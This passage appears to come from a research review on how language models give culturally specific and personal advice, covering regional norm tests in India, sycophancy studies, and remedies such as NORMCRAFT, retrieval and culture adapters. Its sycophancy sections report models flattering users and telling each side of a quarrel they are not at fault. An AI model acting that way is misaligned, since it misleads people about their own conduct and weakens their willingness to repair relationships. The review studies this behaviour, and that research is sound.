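Some of this variation may not be real. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, and panels of five are very small. Suppose people in two regions split 60:40 in the same way between two answers. A panel would still reach a consensus by chance 42% of the time, sometimes on the less popular answer. When both panels reached a consensus, they would disagree in about a third of cases. The participants also came from an online research platform, so people in villages could well have answered differently.

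In these results, a national answer key would hide more regional differences about festivals, a typical community topic, than about relationships. All five regions shared an answer to 1.8% of the questions about festivals and rituals, compared with 10.5% of those about interpersonal relations and 22.6% of those about traffic. However, the relationship questions were about general customs, such as the gift for new parents, and not about one person's predicament.

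Madhusudan and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the regional answers. Even when the question named the region, 13.4% to 20.9% of replies were fully correct and another 61% to 75% were partly correct. When partly correct replies earned half marks, every model scored about 50%.

The scoring accounts for much of this. In a sample of 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 lost marks for adding too much. For example, the consensus in West India was to avoid black on auspicious holidays, and models added remarks about mourning and particular weekdays. Those additions might make an answer less precise, but a visitor who followed it would still avoid wearing black on those holidays.

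A separate test showed a clearer weakness. Its 79 multiple-choice questions offered the regions' different answers without naming the region each came from. All eight models chose Central India's answers 25% to 46% more often than expected, and they favoured the North's to a lesser degree. A family in Kolkata that doesn't say where it lives is therefore more likely to get advice that suits Delhi or Bhopal.

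### Siding with the person who asks

Disagreement and missing facts can make a good reply look bad. Another problem is that models tend to take the asker's side when they give advice about conflicts.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to advice, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. It defined a reply as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much. In one example, visitors to a park without bins had left their rubbish hanging from a tree. A Reddit commenter told them that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. On average, eight models absolved 42% of posters whom Reddit users had blamed.

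That figure doesn't show whether GPT-4o flattered the visitors or simply didn't apply the norm about parks. To separate these explanations, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (*ELEPHANT*, 2026) had models judge the same conflict from both sides. They took 1,591 posts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged each version, answering only "at fault" or "not at fault".

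In one pair, a mother calls her daughter "young and stupid" during an argument, and the daughter then refuses to help her. Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed the mother whichever of them was asking. GPT-4o told each of them that she wasn't at fault.

A model that doesn't know a norm will misjudge the mother's remark no matter who describes it, whereas a model that sides with the asker will judge the same remark differently depending on who describes it. The second model's errors will predictably favour what the user would like to hear. It could pass every etiquette test in which nobody has a stake and still tell each partner in a quarrel that the other should apologise.

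The researchers ran a similar test on etiquette, using 858 NormAd situations in which someone breaks a norm. One version came from the person who broke the norm and the other from someone who took offence, and both ended with a question such as "Am I right here?" The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models sided with both people.

| Model | Reddit conflicts | NormAd etiquette |
|---|---|---|
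| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68 | 28 |

On average, the 11 models sided with both people in 48% of the Reddit conflicts and 34% of the etiquette situations. Most models did much better on one test than on the other, so neither result predicts how a model will handle personal advice in general. GPT-5, the newest model tested, sided with both people far less often than most models in the Reddit conflicts, but more often than most in the etiquette situations.

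The etiquette figures are harder to interpret. A guest who ate with his left hand in Delhi may have acted reasonably if he had never heard of the custom, and his host may still be right to feel hurt, so answering "yes" to both isn't necessarily a contradiction. The host's version may also be the only one that explains the custom, and a model without that information could give two different verdicts without favoring either person.

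The Reddit figures probably overstate the problem too. Models could not answer that nobody was at fault. A model that answered "not at fault" 70% of the time at random would absolve both people in 49% of pairs (0.7²), about the same as the 48% average across all 11 models. General leniency could therefore explain much of the result, though the explanation makes little difference to a user who is in the wrong.

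The retold stories are another weakness, because 52% of them had lost important details, according to Wang's five-week project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026). If the mother's version leaves out the insult, "not at fault" may be the right answer to the story as told. Keeping only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, absolved both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

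When models answered in their own words, they were agreeable in subtler ways. On 3,027 requests for general advice, they offered emotional validation 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Some of this is good manners, since a person who asks how to make friends after having a baby may appreciate a kind word before the suggestions. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human rate as ideal.

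### Where does the habit come from?

A common explanation is that companies train models on which replies people prefer, and people prefer agreeable ones. ELEPHANT provides some support for this. In three preference datasets, 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice contained emotional validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation by scoring three small open models after each stage of training. They averaged four ELEPHANT measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, without subtracting the human rates. The scores, in percent, were:

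| Model | After initial training on text | After learning from example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase came during training on example replies. Preference training raised the score of only one model, by four points. The two findings are compatible, because preference data can slightly favor agreeable replies without adding much to a tendency the model already has. But these models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and the average leaves out the test with both sides of a conflict. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

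### How agreeable advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to either affirm or criticise what they had done.

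After eight turns of conversation, people who talked to the affirming model felt 1.04 points more in the right than the others on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after affirmation.

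People still rated the affirming replies as better and said they would be more likely to come back for advice. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't weaken its influence on their judgement.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people may have been right to feel no need to apologise. The study also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later made peace.

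Still, it suggests that errors in personal advice can be harder to catch than errors about a community. Someone given the wrong date for a festival will probably find out, but someone wrongly told she is right in a dispute with her sister has less reason to check.

### When should a model ask?

When the right answer depends on a fact the user left out, a model can ask for that fact. Suppose many people ask whether to bring a present to a colleague's leaving drinks, and the right answer is yes for the 60% who worked closely with the colleague and no for the rest. A model that gives everyone the same answer will be right for at most 60% of them. If it first asks how closely they worked with the colleague, it can give each person the right answer.

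A follow-up question is less useful when nearly all users are in the same position. If the answer were yes for 95% of them, asking would help at most one in 20 and delay the rest. Cheng and colleagues suggest in *ELEPHANT* that models ask follow-up questions, for instance about someone's qualifications when they say they can do a job, but they warn that asking every time would make conversations worse. How a model should decide when to ask is an open problem.

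In the Reddit study, models seldom chose "more information needed", one of the five possible verdicts. GPT-4 chose it in 0% of cases, and only Mistral 7B chose it often, at 11.3%. Reddit's own rate was about 2%, but posts there are usually much more detailed than a one-line request to a chatbot. Tests can also discourage questions. For example, a reply that only asked which region of India the new parents lived in would get an entailment score close to zero.

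None of these studies measured whether asking the user a question leads to better advice, so the argument for asking is mainly the arithmetic. That arithmetic doesn't apply when people who know all the facts still disagree, as they do about the wine. In those cases, a useful reply would tell the user that opinions differ and what drawbacks each choice might have. When the user's wishes matter, the model can learn them only by asking.

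Asking the user questions may do little to keep a model from taking her side, because she will answer from her own point of view. A question about the other person, such as how her sister would describe the argument, might work better. In the experiments on agreeable advice, the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and the researchers suggest this is one reason people became less willing to make up.

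## What narrows the gap, and what does that show about its cause?

Remedies can help test explanations for the gap, although researchers mostly designed them to raise scores. If a model gives good advice once someone tells it the norm, its earlier mistake was a failure to recall the norm or to notice that it mattered. If the advice stays bad, the model has trouble applying norms.

By this test, models seldom have trouble applying a simple norm. The three models that Arif and colleagues tested nearly always gave suitable advice when the prompt contained both the country and the right norm. When it contained the norm but not the country, they did so only 76% to 82% of the time, because they often treated norms that differed from their defaults as doubtful. Qwen called a Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect, but accepted it once the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia.

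The models also recognised more norms than they mentioned. Even when they picked the correct option out of two for a country, their open-ended advice on the same situation was suitable only 65% to 81% of the time. Some of those picks were lucky guesses, but the advice also had real omissions. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma listed thermal baths, museums and walks but not family, although the reference norm was that free time revolves around family. When the prompt included the value behind the norm, Gemma put visiting relatives first.

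### Writing the norms down first

NORMCRAFT, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses two models. One writes up to three norms relevant to a question. The other, the responder, receives the question and these norms and writes the answer. For example, if someone asks about sunscreen for a trip, the norms might lead the responder to mention suitable clothing as well.

To train the norm writer, the researchers took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scenes in which someone was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,290 of these scenes to write the norm behind each one. The responder, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, got no extra training.

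The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a 2024 benchmark on local customs and laws. Most describe conduct that conflicts with a custom. A judge model listed the norms in each answer and compared them with the reference norm. "Coverage" in the table is the percentage of answers with at least one matching norm, and "matching" is the average percentage of an answer's norms that match. All rows use the same 4-billion-parameter model to answer the questions.

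| Method | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld matching | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Reasoning before answering | 57.6 | 37.7 | 77.1 | 19.7 |
| Norms found by keyword search | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned responder | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 |
| Untrained norm writer | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Trained norm writer (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

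On SafeWorld, most of the gain in coverage came from adding a norm writer, not from training it. Two people who checked answers to 50 of the questions found the same pattern. They put coverage at 51% for direct answers, 73% with the trained norm writer (NORMCRAFT) and 75% with an untrained one given three examples in its prompt. The difference between the two norm writers could easily be due to chance.

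### Did the norm writer know more than the responder?

SafeWorld coverage rose from 52.4% to 75.4% even when an untrained copy of the responder wrote the norms, rather than a larger model that might know norms the responder had never learned. The copy had exactly the same knowledge, so the responder must have known many of the norms it left out.

Extra knowledge helped less. When Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, wrote the norms, coverage was 84.3%, nine points higher than when a copy of the responder wrote them. The trained 9-billion-parameter writer also raised the coverage of a 27-billion-parameter responder from 65.4% to 78.9%, although the larger model presumably knew at least as many norms.

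These results suggest that the responders often failed to notice a relevant norm, but the norm writer had a large hint. For 407 of the 483 questions, Zhang and colleagues told it that the conduct violated a norm and asked it to state that norm. When the responder reasoned before answering but didn't have this hint, coverage reached only 57.6%. The researchers used neutral instructions for the other 76 questions but don't report separate scores for direct answers to them, so it is unclear how much a norm writer would help someone whose request contains no sign that anything is wrong.

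### Why did CultureBank coverage barely change?

The CultureBank instructions contained no such hint, and NORMCRAFT raised coverage there by only 0.3 points. This is consistent with the hint having caused much of the gain on SafeWorld, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

One difference is answer length, since the responder had to answer in four to eight sentences on SafeWorld but could write about a thousand words on CultureBank. A long answer can mention many customs, and one of them is likely to match a broad reference norm. This probably explains why direct answers had high coverage even though only 17.2% of their norms matched.

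NORMCRAFT raised that share to 28.1%, but an answer can score higher just by stating fewer norms. An answer with six norms, one of which matches the reference, scores 17%, and dropping two of the unmatched norms raises its score to 25%. The fine-tuned responder, trained on answers of three to six sentences, scored highest, at 34.9%. The dropped norms may be true, since the judge only checks whether they match the reference. Still, someone asking for advice might well prefer the shorter answer.

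The scoring was also harsher on CultureBank. When the norm writer's output had the wrong format, the responder still answered SafeWorld questions directly, but on CultureBank the answer scored zero. This may explain part of the untrained writers' poor results. Coverage with the smallest writer rose from 27.6% to 76.9% after training, which looks more like learning the format than learning norms.

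### Looking norms up

Retrieval (searching a collection of texts and adding the results to the prompt) made the CultureBank answers much worse. Coverage fell from 81.3% to 45.3% with keyword search and to 50.1% with search by meaning. But the researchers searched only the norms in NORMCRAFT's training data, which often can't have included the right one. So the result mainly shows that irrelevant norms can mislead a model, even with a warning in the prompt that they may be irrelevant.

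A wider search works better for factual questions. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared Google search with a collection built from CultureBank and three other datasets. Google search improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on NormAd and on questions about everyday life in ten countries. For example, the model named Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team until it could use search, when it correctly chose Ethiopian Coffee. Its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2%.

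The purpose-built collection helped less with NormAd. The retrieved texts were often about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Such mismatches could be a serious problem for personal questions. A page on Korean weddings may include how much money guests usually give, but not whether someone should attend after falling out with the bride.

Neither method clearly improved open-ended writing. Gemini wrote stories set in the ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Ratings did not differ significantly between stories written with and without retrieval. Search sometimes led the model to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its scores. The test may therefore underestimate how much culture the model could convey. The models also date from 2024.

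### Prompts, extra training and adapters

Some changes to the prompt help a model use information it already has. Arif and colleagues found that naming the country improved advice considerably, and Miao and colleagues closed most of the gap in choosing units by telling models to work out the user's background first. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports only a modest improvement from asking in the local language.

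More elaborate prompts can lower a model's score. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B to reason like an anthropologist about true-or-false questions from CulturalBench. Its score fell for four of the five countries tested, and its average fell from 42 to 32 out of 100.

The researchers' own method, CultureManager, raised the average to 60. It turns web pages into about 1,000 practice questions per culture and trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each culture's questions. The model then classifies each incoming question by culture and switches on the matching adapter. Some of the improvement may come from practising the question format, but training on sample questions from the test raised the average only to 47.

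This remedy suggests that the model lacked knowledge, whereas NORMCRAFT's results suggest that it had the knowledge but failed to recognize when it applied. The two findings are compatible because CulturalBench's questions are directly about customs, so the model doesn't have to recognize when a custom is relevant.

It is less clear that each culture needs its own adapter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that training on several cultures at once causes interference, and a shared adapter did worse on their other tasks, such as detecting spam and hate speech. But when they trained models on answers to a values survey, pooling five countries slightly raised the average CulturalBench score, from 47 to 50. Selecting one culture also doesn't suit questions that involve two, such as how a Frenchwoman should behave when visiting her Japanese in-laws, and the researchers didn't test such questions.

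Fine-tuning a whole model has given mixed results. It raised CultureBank scores only slightly but greatly improved ritual politeness in the taarof scenarios, where the training covered one narrow skill. It can also make a model less likely to give the right advice when the prompt contains a false norm. After Arif and colleagues trained their models on good advice for named countries, the rate of right advice on such prompts fell from 17% to 6% for Llama and from 41% to 15% for Qwen.

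Adding training examples that corrected false norms raised the rate to between 85% and 92%, but suitable answers became five to seven percentage points less common when the norm in the prompt was true. These models were also less likely to follow a genuine request from someone in the scene. For example, such a model might advise a host in Indonesia to put a present aside even though the guest has asked her to open it.

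### What happens when a model applies norms too widely?

The tests of NORMCRAFT reward a model for mentioning norms but don't check whether it can leave them out when none is relevant. Every SafeWorld question has a reference norm, and the researchers kept only CultureBank questions to which a norm was relevant. All 1,290 training examples also contained at least one norm, so the norm writer was never trained on a case where the right output was no norm.

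This could be a nuisance in everyday use. Suppose a norm matters in 50 of 1,000 requests, and the norm writer leads the responder to mention it in 77% of those cases. If it also prompts a needless reminder in 10% of the other requests, users will get about 38 useful reminders and 95 needless ones.

A relevant norm can still be the wrong basis for advice. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between following a local norm and allowing a personal preference. At a meal in India, for instance, the norm might be to wait for the host, while a guest might prefer to start while the food is hot. Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini were more flexible.

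The models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and enforced norms more often in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Some of this may reflect how strict those societies really are, but it could also reflect a stereotype. A model might tell a user in Jakarta to conform but tell a user in Toronto with the same problem to do what she prefers.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed least about situations in their own country, perhaps because they knew more exceptions, so a norm may look more settled to outsiders than it is. Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini chose the norm more often than people did, while OLMo chose it much less often. No model tracked well which situations people disagreed about, with a correlation of at most 0.24.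 Telling the models to answer as someone of a given country, age and gender brought some closer to people's answers but moved others further away.

NORMCRAFT's training norms come from the same dataset, but only from the options that follow the culture. The norm writer therefore learned what people are expected to do, but not why they might do otherwise. Zhang and colleagues warn that its output could reinforce stereotypes or turn a common practice into an obligation. They recommend letting users challenge a norm or decline advice based on it.

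Web search carries a similar risk. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked models to guess the nationality of "a fighter" from four options, where the right answer was that the models couldn't tell. Gemini chose the stereotype considerably more often when it could search the web.

### Do the remedies help more with personal questions?

None of these studies shows that a remedy helps personal-life questions more than community topics. Zhang and colleagues didn't report their CultureBank scores by topic, and CultureManager's tests don't include personal advice.

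SafeWorld can be roughly compared with the social studies questions in SOCIAL, which are closer to community topics. NORMCRAFT removed about half of the failures that direct answers left on SafeWorld and about three-fifths of those on SOCIAL. The gain in percentage points was much larger for etiquette, with coverage on SafeWorld rising by 24 points and accuracy on SOCIAL rising from 94.0% to 97.7%, but SOCIAL left little room for improvement.

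The untrained norm writer removed more than 40% of the failures on SafeWorld but only about a tenth on SOCIAL. This could be because SOCIAL's questions are direct, so a reminder to think about norms adds little. But the SafeWorld instructions also contained the hint about a violation, and the two tests measure success differently.

Two smaller findings concern personal decisions more closely. In the study by Borah and colleagues, models generally matched the majority better on what is appropriate than on what people would do themselves. Arif and colleagues read 60 partly suitable answers and found that 14 mentioned the custom as one option and left the choice to the individual, mostly in cases about family obligations and hierarchy. Their scoring counts this as a shortcoming, but it may be the better answer for a daughter deciding whether her father should move in.

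A fair test would add a norm writer, without any hint, to both kinds of question. If personal questions are harder only because their norms are hidden, the norm writer should help more with "What should I pack for New Year at my in-laws' in Osaka?" than with "How do Japanese families celebrate New Year?" When both questions are embedded, it should help equally with both.
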